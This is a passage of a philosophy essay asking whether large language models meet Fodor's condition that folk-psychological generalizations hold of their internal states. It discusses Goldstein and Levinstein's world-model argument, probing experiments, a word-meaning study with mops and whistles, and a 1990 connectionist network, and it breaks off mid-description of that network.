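# Do neural networks reason as folk psychology says? Fodor's third condition and language models

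## Fodor's three conditions and what the third one asks

Folk psychology, or commonsense psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Mary, who walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. This explanation doesn't mention muscles or neurons, but it lets us predict that Mary will open the refrigerator door and infer that she would not have gone if she had believed the juice was finished.

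Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes. Each has a kind (belief, desire, fear) and a content, which is given by a that-clause, as in "Mary believes *that there is juice in the refrigerator*." Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one hopes that it will rain and the other fears that it will.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) spent much of his career defending the core of folk psychology as the starting point for a science of the mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply his conditions for taking beliefs and desires seriously to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that these models meet even the condition that concerns patterns of reasoning. Whether the models do meet it depends a good deal on what Fodor required.

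Fodor thought that folk psychology had an astonishing record of predicting behavior. In the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which José Luis Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* reprints, he gives the example of a stranger who telephones to invite him to lecture. Fodor replies that he will be on the three o'clock flight, and days later the two men meet at an airport. Mechanics could not have predicted the meeting, and the best way to find out where Fodor's body will be next Thursday is to ask him.

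Folk psychology is more than a set of proverbs such as "a burnt child fears the fire". Fodor's example is Hermia in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who suspects Demetrius of killing his rival Lysander. No true generalization links rivalry directly to murder, so Hermia must be relying on something like "people prefer their rivals' discomfiture", which does not mention behaviour, together with further assumptions about how preferences and beliefs combine to produce action. The principles of folk psychology mostly concern unobservable states, and they yield predictions only in combination. Fodor took this as a mark of a deep theory.

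### The list of 1987

Suppose that a scientific psychology arrives, with its own technical terms. How could anyone tell whether it had kept beliefs and desires or thrown them out? Chemistry raises the same puzzle: one can argue over whether dephlogisticated matter turned out not to exist or turned out to be oxidized matter. Fodor settled the question for psychology by stipulation. A psychology endorses the propositional attitudes, he wrote, just in case it postulates states that satisfy three conditions:

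1. They are semantically evaluable.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The implicit generalizations of commonsense belief/desire psychology are largely true of them.

A mental state is semantically evaluable if it can be assessed against the world. Beliefs are true or false, and desires are fulfilled or frustrated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. A state's content determines which facts matter to that assessment. Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father is true because of what his uncle did, and the fact that two is prime is irrelevant to it.

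When Fodor said that mental states have causal powers, he meant that events in the environment cause them, that they cause behaviour, and that they cause one another, as in a chain of thought that ends in a new belief. He insisted that the same state has both content and causal powers. For example, the belief that makes Hamlet treat his mother so badly is itself true or false.

A state could pass both of these tests and still be nothing like a belief. Imagine a state that means that it is raining and whose only effect is to make its owner hum. It has a truth value and it causes something, but it never leads its owner to take an umbrella or to think that the streets will be wet. Fodor's third condition rules out such states by requiring that the causal powers of the attitudes be more or less what common sense takes them to be.

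Fodor declined to say exactly which generalizations have to survive. He wasn't worried about how much of folk psychology has to be true for there to be beliefs at all, and answered, "Some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference." He cheerfully accepted that much of what common sense holds about the mind must be false, since a great deal of mental life seems to be unconscious and a great deal of it unlearned, both contrary to ordinary opinion. But he could hardly imagine a psychology of action that endorsed propositional attitudes and left out the relations among beliefs, desires and intentions that decision theory describes. He also couldn't imagine a psychology of language on which English speakers did not know that "the cat is on the mat" is the standard way to communicate the belief that the cat is on the mat, and likewise for every other sentence.

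### Two generalizations and their exceptions

Two schematic generalizations make the condition concrete. One describes inference:

*If x believes that P, and x believes that if P then Q, then, other things being equal, x comes to believe that Q.*

The other describes practical reasoning, which runs from what one wants and believes to what one does:

*If x wants that P, and x believes that doing A will bring about P, then, other things being equal, x tries to do A.*

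Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses the inferential pattern as an example of how beliefs generate further beliefs. Fodor gives a simpler example of an inferential generalization, that someone who believes that Claudius killed the king will, other things being equal, believe that somebody killed the king. His practical generalization differs slightly from the one above. In it, x wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, believes that x can bring Q about, and so tries to bring Q about. Fodor's x therefore thinks Q is necessary for P, whereas in the simpler version above A may be only one of several ways of getting P, so "other things being equal" has to cover the case in which x knows an easier way.

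The first generalization holds for any P and Q, provided the same P appears in both beliefs. If x believes that the shop is shut, and also believes that if the *bank* is shut then there will be no cash, the schema yields no prediction. Fodor stressed that folk psychology is general because it abstracts from content as well as from persons. So even very good performance on one subject does not show that a system fits the pattern. One needs to know whether a state with one content leads to a state with a suitably related content, and whether this continues as the contents vary.

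Critics of folk psychology argue that its generalizations are either false or, once hedged with "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*), empty. One such generalization is that anyone who says "I'll be at your airport" intends to be there. It fails if the speaker is lying, is talking in his sleep, or speaks only Urdu and made the sounds by accident. With the hedge added, it seems to mean only that he intends to be there unless he doesn't, which no event could refute.

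Fodor answered that geology's generalizations have exceptions too, and nobody concludes that geology is empty. A meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it freezes, somebody builds a dam, or the world ends. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of mind, had argued that real sciences, unlike folk psychology, can in principle replace their hedges with a full list of exceptions. Fodor denied that this is true of any science except basic physics. Geologists cannot list the exceptions in the vocabulary of geology, because dams and weather are not geological categories, so some other science has to explain them. Exceptions in psychology are also explained by other sciences, as when brain damage stops a man from recognizing familiar objects.

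The comparison is a good one, but Fodor did not fully explain how a generalization can be both hedged and informative. He called that "a long story" and gave only the outline, which is that the generalization holds wherever the idealizations of its science hold. Nobody has written down the idealizations of folk psychology. The river example still suggests a working rule, though Fodor did not put it this way. Exceptions do no harm to a generalization when something outside the pattern explains them, but the hedge no longer protects it once many exceptions have no such explanation.

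"Largely" allows some of the generalizations to be false, whereas the hedge allows exceptions to a single generalization. A psychology might reject the commonsense view that people always know why they acted and still count as a psychology of belief and desire.

With both allowances in place, human lapses in logic are not a problem. Stich observes that people do not draw every inference open to them, and that some they do draw are invalid. A man may believe that the museum closes on Mondays, know that today is Monday, and still set off for the museum. Folk psychology can explain this by saying that he was distracted or never put the two thoughts together. A creature that instantly believed every consequence of its beliefs would be a better logician than any human, but it would fit the commonsense picture rather poorly. The generalization can have exceptions because it describes a tendency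 of believers. Exceptions would undermine the corresponding rule of logic, which describes which conclusions follow from which premises.

Bogdan (1989) raises a harder objection in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*. He grants that the thoughts P, and that P entails Q, can cause the thought Q. He argues that this happens neatly when these are the only things on one's mind, which is rare. Most of what a person hears in a normal conversation has no effect on what she does. She responds to what is new or important given her memories and plans, and novelty and importance are not features of a thought's content. Bogdan can be right that content alone does not drive thought without refuting the hedged schemas, since a defender can count relevance among the things that must be equal. But if relevance largely determines which thoughts have effects, the two schemas describe only part of how beliefs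 behave, and a test that presents P and "if P then Q" side by side and requires Q as the answer examines the pattern under the easiest conditions.

### How inner symbols could obey the generalizations

None of this explains how a physical object could conform to such generalizations. The thoughts that cause a belief are often good reasons for it. Fodor pointed to Sherlock Holmes, whose account of how he came to suspect the doctor's snake is also an argument that the doctor did it. But physical causes operate through properties such as mass, charge and shape, and meaning does not seem to be one of them. It is therefore unclear why a state that means one thing should so regularly cause a state whose meaning follows from it.

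Fodor's answer, the representational theory of mind, makes two claims. The first is that to believe that P is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, an inner symbol that means that P, and to want that P is to stand in a different relation to a symbol with the same meaning. Fodor liked to speak of symbols in a "belief box" or a "desire box", an idea he credited to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. The boxes are shorthand for causal roles, not places in the head. The second claim is that thinking is a causal sequence in which such symbols occur. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the symbols combine by rules, as words do in sentences, so the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and how they are arranged.

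*Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates Fodor's theory with an inference. A thinker believes that if John ran, then Mary swam. On this theory, her belief box holds a compound symbol, which we can write as IF J THEN M. When she sees John running, the symbol J enters the box. Suppose her brain contains a mechanism that is disposed to add a copy of the part after THEN whenever the box holds both an IF–THEN symbol and a separate symbol of the same shape as the part after IF. J matches the part after IF, so the mechanism adds M to the box, and she comes to believe that Mary swam.

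The mechanism responded only to the shapes of the symbols, roughly as a lock responds to the cut of a key, and not to John, Mary or swimming. It would treat a symbol meaning "if it rains, the match is off" in exactly the same way. Yet its operation respects meaning, because if both of the original symbols are true, the added one must be true as well. Logicians had already shown that rules of inference can be stated over the form of sentences alone, and Alan Turing had shown that a machine can follow such rules. Fodor thought the combination "a perfectly terrific idea", not least because computers show that it works.

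Practical reasoning would work the same way. Fodor's example is the thought "It's going to rain; so I'll go indoors". Spelled out, this needs a symbol in the desire box meaning that the thinker stays dry, and one in the belief box meaning that going indoors will keep her dry. A mechanism that matches the two produces the intention to go indoors.

Fodor's theory requires an inner sentence for a belief or other attitude only when that attitude actually figures as a cause in a mental process. It therefore allows that most people believed there were no elephants on Jupiter before anyone brought the matter up, even though they had no sentence to that effect in their heads. Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's earlier book, raised a more awkward case, in which the designer of one chess program says of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful for beating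 the program, but no such thought is written anywhere in its code. Fodor replied by distinguishing symbols from the rules that govern them. The program explicitly represents positions on the board, but a rule can be built into its operation without being represented anywhere. On this view, the designer's remark does not by itself identify an inner state that causes the moves.

The third condition does not require sentences in the head. Fodor lists the conditions first, then introduces the representational theory as a "more or less" empirical theory that would, if true, show how states could satisfy them. In the 1970s he argued for inner sentences on the grounds that every remotely plausible model of cognition presupposed them, or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* puts it, that they were the only game in town. That argument weakened in the 1980s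 with the spread of neural networks, models that compute without presupposing sentence-like symbols. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn then offered other arguments, including one based on the fact that thoughts come in families: a mind that can think that Bill is boring and Fred is funny can also think that Fred is funny and Bill is boring. They held that only symbols with parts explain this.

Fodor thought the connection was close, and wrote that, given belief in the attitudes, the representational theory was "practically mandatory". But he reached that conclusion by argument, and other philosophers have resisted it. Some propose that beliefs are relations to inner maps. This proposal has trouble with conditional beliefs, which the inferential schema needs, because there seems to be no map of "if Domingo does not sing, the concert is off". So a system without inner sentences can meet the third condition,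 provided that it has some state that functions as a conditional belief.

### Two books, and what the list is a test of

Goldstein and Levinstein credit the condition on reasoning to Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The numbered list comes from page 10 of *Psychosemantics*. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote it in their long review, *Staving Off Catastrophe*, and treat it as a stipulation they are willing to accept.

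The earlier book opens with a chapter on why sciences such as psychology need not reduce to physics, a theme that returns in the later remarks about rivers. It then argues that the best psychological theories of the day presupposed an inner medium of representation, and that a child could not learn a first spoken language without already having an inner one. *Psychosemantics* uses this inner language for a different purpose, to examine whether it can save folk psychology from its critics.

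The date matters only because the subject changed with it. Goldstein and Levinstein present the condition as one that genuine mental representations must satisfy, whereas Fodor's 1987 list gives the conditions under which a psychology endorses beliefs and desires. These are different requirements if some representations are not beliefs, and on Fodor's own theory many are not.

Vision is the standard example. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, psychologists have described the visual system as using a kind of unconscious inference to work out the shapes and distances of objects from the light on the retina. In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor argued that this research presupposes mental representations. He later held that perception and language processing are largely sealed off from the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. When someone hears a sentence, states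 of her language system represent its grammatical structure, even if she has no beliefs about noun phrases.

Stich had called such states subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below belief". One of his examples is an experiment by Béla Julesz, who showed people two random patterns of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the patterns were identical, people saw a flat surface. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch appeared to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Viewers came to believe that some dots looked nearer, but could not say why. Some state in them must have registered the small difference between the two images, and it helped cause the belief. Stich says we are strongly inclined not to call this state a belief.

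He traced the inclination to two features that beliefs have and these states lack. First, people can normally report what they believe, but they cannot report the disparity between their retinal images. Second, beliefs are what he called "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can contribute to an inference to almost any other, given suitable help from other beliefs. A stored rule of grammar, by contrast, contributes to very little besides judgments about sentences.

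The two features usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A later post on The Brains Blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who has conscious access to an inner representation of some principle of syntax and believes that if the principle is true, then Chomsky is mistaken, but who has no tendency to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Whether or not we call the representation a belief, it fails the inferential generalization. That failure is what matters for Fodor's third condition, since none of his conditions requires that a person be able to report the state.

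States of early vision and parsing have contents that can be accurate or inaccurate, and they have effects, but they don't interact freely with other beliefs in the way the inferential schema describes. If the third condition applied to all representations, it would exclude some of the mental representations that Fodor's 1975 argument relied on. The visual system may reason in Helmholtz's sense, and to that extent it follows familiar patterns, but its transitions stay within one subject matter, whereas the schema holds "whatever the P and Q may be". The third condition is better read as separating beliefs and desires from other representations. A network that fails it may still represent the world, so evidence that a network represents the world does not show that it meets the condition. The condition is still the right one for Goldstein and Levinstein to worry about, because their larger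 question is whether language models have beliefs and desires.

Fodor was not equally firm about all three conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its summary of his work, names only content and causal power as features he expected a mature psychology to preserve, and notes that he came to doubt whether the everyday category of belief was precise enough for science. In a passage of *Psychosemantics* that Jones and colleagues quote, he also makes the vindication of the attitudes depend on states with both semantic and causal properties, and does not mention the generalizations. His reviewers still held him to all three conditions. They suspected that his technical notion of "narrow" content, the part of a thought's content that depends only on the state of the brain, would pick out states that satisfied neither the semantic condition nor the one about generalizations. They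 were right to keep the third condition, because without it the humming state described earlier would qualify.

### Looking inside a language model

Applying Fodor's conditions to a language model requires knowing where its states are. Current models are transformers, a type of neural network that receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises these lists, adding information from earlier tokens, and the network uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in these. Researchers use a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read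 some fact off the activations, such as whether a word is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and see whether the output changes as it should. After "I ate these", a model should favour "apples" over "apple". If changing the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the likelier word, the model uses the state that the probe found.

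## The argument that language models meet the third condition

Much of the evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* comes from probes and edits of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in July 2026. They collect five conditions from leading theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet them all. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, they must cause its behaviour, reasoning with them must follow patterns familiar from folk psychology, their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent, and they must have arisen through some process of selection, such as evolution or training. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether the models also have beliefs and desires as a separate question.

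Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caring whether language models have beliefs and desires. First, people understand one another through beliefs and desires, and as they deal more with language models, it is worth knowing whether the same explanations are true of the models or only a metaphor. Second, desires bear on moral status. On one prominent account, frustrating a being's desires is a way of harming it, so people might be able to wrong a system that has desires, although Goldstein and Levinstein allow that this may also require consciousness. Third, much of the worry about advanced AI assumes that the systems will have goals and some view of how to reach them. If something prevents them from having either, it is less clear what making them safe would involve. The moral and safety reasons both depend on desires or goals, which a model could lack even if it represented the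 world in great detail.

### From world models to ordinary reasoning

The part of the paper that concerns Fodor's third condition is short. It comes to roughly this:

1. To meet the condition, a system's representations must drive its behaviour in a way that resembles ordinary reasoning.
2. Researchers can test whether they do by looking for a world model.
3. Language models have world models.
4. So language models meet the condition.

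A world model is an internal representation of the objects in some domain, their properties and how they change, which a system uses to make predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein add that it must be coherent across contexts and abstract enough to apply to new cases. They draw on several experiments to argue that language models have world models. One network trained on Othello games keeps track of the board, others keep track of the hidden processes that generated their training data, and another learned a general method for modular addition. They also cite GPT-4's judgments about household objects, and a map of places and dates inside Meta's Llama-2.

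The numbered version states the argument less cautiously than the original. Goldstein and Levinstein call the search for world models "one way" of investigating "this kind of condition", which doesn't commit them to the view that a world model is enough. But they do conclude that language models meet the condition. In their summary of the argument, the condition is that reasoning follows familiar patterns, while the finding is that models have a "capacity for effective reasoning about the world". Reasoning can be effective without following familiar patterns. For example, a chess program reasons effectively about chess by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does.

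How much this matters depends on what the condition requires. It has three possible readings, which neither Fodor nor Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish. On a weak reading, internal states need only support effective reasoning about the world. On an inferential reading, states with certain contents must lead to other states the way beliefs lead to other beliefs in ordinary inference, whatever the subject. On a full reading, beliefs and desires must also jointly produce action the way folk psychology says they do. Fodor's list is closest to the full reading, since it mentions "belief/desire psychology".

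Goldstein and Levinstein require that representations influence behaviour "in ways that match the laws of folk psychology". Those laws include the generalization about practical reasoning, so the requirement expresses the full reading of the third condition, or at least the inferential one. Their claim that language models have world models supports only the weak reading, because a system can have an accurate model of a domain and use it well without its states combining as beliefs do. To get from the weak reading to the stronger one, the argument needs the premise that a world model is a test of ordinary reasoning.

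The weak reading avoids the problem. The argument then succeeds if the experiments hold up, but the condition no longer distinguishes beliefs from much else. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree. A robot vacuum that maps a flat and uses the map to return to its charger reasons effectively about the flat, in a small way. Its record of the sofa's position affects its route, but could never combine with the thought that if the sofa is there, the guests will have somewhere to sleep.

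### The missing premise

To reach the inferential reading, the argument needs something like this:

*If a system's world model lets it reason effectively about a wide and open-ended range of subjects, its states largely lead to one another as beliefs with the same contents would.*

There is a good case that language models meet the third condition. A system that deals with only a few situations can store the right response to each, but a language model has to continue texts about shops, tides, divorces and tax law, often in combinations nobody has written about before. It can't store an answer for every combination. The compact solution is to have some general way of getting from one content to another that follows from it, and training favors compact solutions.

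The training data is another reason to expect language models to meet the condition. The network trained on Othello learned from moves in a game, whereas a language model learns from what people write, which includes their reasoning. An author who has mentioned that the shop shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday will usually go on to write something consistent with the shop being shut. So in predicting text, unlike in playing chess, reasoning effectively and reasoning in the familiar way should often produce the same result. And since Fodor required only that the generalizations be *largely* true, a model would not have to match human inference at every point.

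The model might satisfy the schema even if, as one could object, it only predicts what writers will infer. It might do so through beliefs about writers rather than beliefs about shops. Similarly, an atheist who knows some theology can predict the conclusion of a sermon, without accepting any of it, by ordinary inference from beliefs about the preacher.

I think the more serious difficulty is that correct conclusions can come from unfamiliar processes.

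The network that learned modular addition represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them with a Fourier algorithm. Goldstein and Levinstein list it as evidence for folk patterns of reasoning, although people rarely add this way. They also report a suggestion that the Othello network picks its moves with thousands of special-purpose rules, and accept that this might make its behaviour "less psychological". A network with enough such rules could give good answers on many subjects without having any state that plays the role of "if P then Q" wherever it is needed.

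Models failed the most direct test of a familiar inference that Goldstein and Levinstein mention. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", although a person who believes that the shop's owner is Ruth will, other things being equal, believe that Ruth is the shop's owner. The finding is not decisive, because it concerns what training stores in the weights, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein's claims are about activations. But it does show that the missing premise is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

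Research on compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts, also bears on the third condition, since the inferential schema needs the same P both alone and inside a conditional. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the evidence in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In tests with artificial datasets, standard transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at building structures they had not seen in training. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests, and performance improved considerably once researchers removed them. Other researchers found a mechanism inside language models that links an entity to its attributes by adding a shared tag to the activations of both. General inference requires keeping track of which attribute belongs to which thing, though a system could do this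 and still draw very few conclusions.

### Mops, pencils and whistles

One experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite compares a language model's judgments directly with people's. Musker and Pavlick's *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) borrows the experiment from the psychologists Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman, who published a theory in 2004 of how people understand words for artifacts. On this theory, people rely on a small causal model with four factors: why someone made the object, what its user is trying to do, what the object is physically like, and what the user does with it. The object's history and the user's goal are remote causes, which work mainly through the physical structure and the action. The reason an object exists should therefore matter much less once someone knows exactly what the object is like.

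The materials are short stories. In the basic mop story, Jane needs to wipe up some water and makes an object out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John, who also has water to wipe up, finds the object and presses the cloth end against the spill. Each of the other versions spoils one factor:

- *History:* the cloth and stick become attached by accident while Jane is clearing out the attic.
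- *Goal:* John is looking for food and picks the thing up absent-mindedly.
- *Structure:* the stick has plastic bags on the end in place of cloth.
- *Action:* John presses the bare wooden end against the water.

Each story is followed by a question about the name (is it appropriate to call this a mop?), the function (does the story illustrate what a mop is for?) or the outcome (is it likely that John wiped up the water?). There are matching stories about a pencil and a whistle. The human participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Musker and Pavlick gave the models the same instructions and stories, and asked for yes-or-no answers in one version and ratings in another.

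GPT-4's answers followed the human pattern closely. Spoiling the structure or the action lowered its judgments more than spoiling the history or the goal. The exception was the question about the name, where structure mattered more than any other factor, as it did for people. The rank correlation with the human data was 0.88 for yes-or-no answers and 0.92 for ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In a second experiment, spoiling either the history or the goal alone lowered GPT-4's ratings, and spoiling both lowered them further, as in people.

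GPT-3 did worse, although its correlation of 0.81 with yes-or-no answers makes the gap look small. The theory predicts that structure matters more than history, and action more than goal, for each of the three questions. GPT-3 matched only four of these six predictions, which shows the gap more clearly. It also treated the three questions almost alike, whereas people and GPT-4 answered the question about the name quite differently from the other two. Yet GPT-3 correctly answered 13 of 15 simple questions about these objects, including whether a mop made of unabsorbent material would work, so a model can have the relevant facts and still not weigh them as people do.

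This experiment comes closest, of the evidence in this part of the argument, to supporting the inferential reading. Discounting an object's history once one knows its structure is a recognizable pattern of human reasoning, and the experiment tested for that pattern as well as for correct answers. But it used only three objects, and its stories have flaws. In one, a man is supposed to fail to call his dog because he whispers its name into a shell instead of blowing into it, but whispering the name could well work. The stories also came from a study published nearly twenty years earlier, so some of the material may have been in GPT-4's training data.

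Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 processes these words as humans do. They reasoned instead that if a model trained on text lacks the contact with physical objects that people have, its success suggests that the test does not detect such contact in people either. They ended by asking what would be a sufficient test of competence if behavioural success is not. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes behaviour from internal representations and from mechanisms, and this experiment examined only behaviour. OpenAI did not let the experimenters see the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers.

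Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this caution. They reply that, since other researchers have found world models inside networks, the answers about mops can "potentially" be read as signs of an inner causal model. This is a fair reason to look for such a model in GPT-4, but weak evidence that it has one, because the other research concerned different networks and subjects.

### Maps, directions and colours

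The map inside Llama-2 is internal evidence that the model has stored a good deal of geography and history in an orderly form, but it doesn't show that the model makes inferences. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the model's activations for the names of places and events, and could read off approximate locations and dates. The same directions in the activations worked for cities and for landmarks, and some individual neurons tracked position or time. But an atlas also stores such information in an orderly form, without inferring anything. To show inference, researchers would have to find that the model uses the location of one place to work out something new about another.

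A study of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick comes closer to that. They showed the model small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with sample answers giving the direction of the 1. When the samples covered only north and east, GPT-3 could still answer questions about south and west. Similarly, it used examples of reds to work out the numerical codes for blues. Goldstein and Levinstein think the model seems to reason as humans do in these cases, and it does move from contents it was shown to others it was not. Still, each inference stays within a single subject, as the visual system's inferences do, whereas the schema for beliefs is not limited to one subject.

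### What the authors leave open

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They note that the rules of Othello are in effect a grammar, which permits some sequences of moves and forbids others, so a network could master them without understanding physical causes. They also report that GPT-4o and similar models failed on simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. Finally, they doubt that there is always a fact of the matter about how closely a system must approximate folk psychology. On their view, language models meet the conditions to a higher degree than Roombas do.

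Their largest reservation concerns desire. They write that even for Fodor, beliefs must play the right part in the whole system and cannot in general be separated from desires. Other philosophers tie belief to desire more closely. Robert Stalnaker defines believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P, along with one's other beliefs, were true. On that definition, a system without desires has no beliefs, however good its world model. For this reason, the paper treats action separately and draws a much more tentative conclusion about beliefs and desires than about representation.

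They leave open whether language models have stable dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which they regard as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires. The published version also discusses agents, systems in which a model carries out long tasks with tools such as code editors. It raises three worries about attributing beliefs and desires to such an agent, even though it is natural to say that the agent believes a test has failed and wants to fix it. A user sets the agent's goals, it usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given it a mix of tendencies without a coherent set of desires behind them. The first worry is perhaps the least serious, since people also acquire desires from their employers and parents, and Fodor's conditions do not restrict where a desire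 comes from.

In the introduction to their preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein wrote that models with both internal representations and dispositions to act "will have a folk psychology". They dropped that sentence from the published introduction and kept only the weaker claim that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of representations and dispositions.

### Arguments that start from conversation

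Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the question can be settled without looking inside a model. In *Going Whole Hog*, they defend the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, starting from what any user can observe. When asked for the capital of France, they say, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris. From such behavior they infer other mental features. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so believes those things. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and having intentions involves having goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and choose answers to questions can reason about both what to do and what is true.

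If this is right, language models satisfy even the full reading, and no probe is needed to show it. One section of the book is titled "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs". Cappelen and Dever point out that other people are black boxes too, and nobody examines a friend's neurons before attributing beliefs to her. They claim that it is reasonable to rely on the connections unless there is strong evidence against them, not that the connections hold by definition.

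However, the last step in the chain, from selecting good answers and actions to reasoning, assumes what the third condition is meant to test. The missing premise makes a similar step from effective reasoning to familiar reasoning. The step is safe with a friend because she has the same kind of brain as everyone else who answers as she does. A language model is built very differently, so its answers alone are weaker evidence of how it arrives at them. Cappelen and Dever have a stronger case when they warn against the opposite mistake of treating every strange error as proof that there is no mind, since children have minds and often make strange errors.

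*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the more modest position that the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models is a reason to accept those ascriptions, though further evidence can defeat that reason. On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If they are right about the intentions, the full reading faces a serious objection. But whether a model's sentences have meaning is a separate question from whether it has mental states. As Goldstein and Levinstein observe, someone with plenty of beliefs and desires can read French aloud phonetically without understanding it.

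Millière and Buckner think behaviour can suggest competence that a system lacks or hide competence that it has, and they recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with work on internal mechanisms. They report that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions: a state must carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires an account of what the state is *supposed* to track, usually based on its history of selection. They do not list conformity to folk psychology as a condition, and they discuss propositional attitudes and reasoning under separate headings. That fits the view that the third condition distinguishes beliefs and desires from other representations.

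Millière and Buckner also describe a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its role in inference. Its defenders argue that language models learn such roles from text, which is full of evidence about how people connect ideas. Millière and Buckner reply that it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns are genuine inferential roles or only simulate them.

When a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can use a probe and an edit to find out whether it had misrepresented the subject and whether this caused the mistake. A similar experiment could test the inferential reading. Researchers would find the states that mean that P and that if P then Q, remove one of them, and see whether the model stops concluding that Q. They would then repeat the test with unrelated contents.

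## A 1990 network that stored sixteen propositions

We can remove a model's belief that P, to see whether it stops concluding that Q, only if the network stores that belief as a separate state. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that one kind of neural network has no such states. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

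Eliminativism is the view that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that eliminativism is true if human memory works like these networks, and they thought it too early to say whether it does. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument, because anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can use it to conclude that human memory does not work like these networks.

### One belief at a time

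Ramsey and colleagues begin their argument by claiming that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and behaviour. They call this propositional modularity. Functional discreteness means that one belief can be gained, lost or active in a given inference separately from the others. Fodor's conditions also require meaning and causal powers, but they don't mention functional discreteness.

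Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this needs a qualification, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him. But she grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

Beliefs and desires can also be active separately. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. Either desire could have been enough to make her go, but common sense allows that this time she went only to see the assistant. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs.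 He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have used either belief or both.

Fodor's third condition requires part of this. The inferential schema describes someone who believes that P and also believes that if P then Q, so people must be able to have one of those beliefs without the other. The schema does not require a fact about which of two sufficient reasons a person used, since Clouseau fits it whichever he used. But without such facts, we could not say, as we ordinarily would, that he reached his conclusion *because* of the train.

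### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to output whether each of sixteen propositions is true. It had sixteen input units, one output unit, and between them four "hidden" units. With every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 connection weights, plus five biases, which are fixed amounts added to a unit's total. Each proposition entered as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature:

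- *Animals:* dogs 11000011, cats 11001100, fish 11110000.
- *Features of dogs or cats:* fur 00001111, paws 00110011, fleas 00111111, legs 00111100.
- *Features of fish:* scales 00110000, fins 00001100, gills 00000011.

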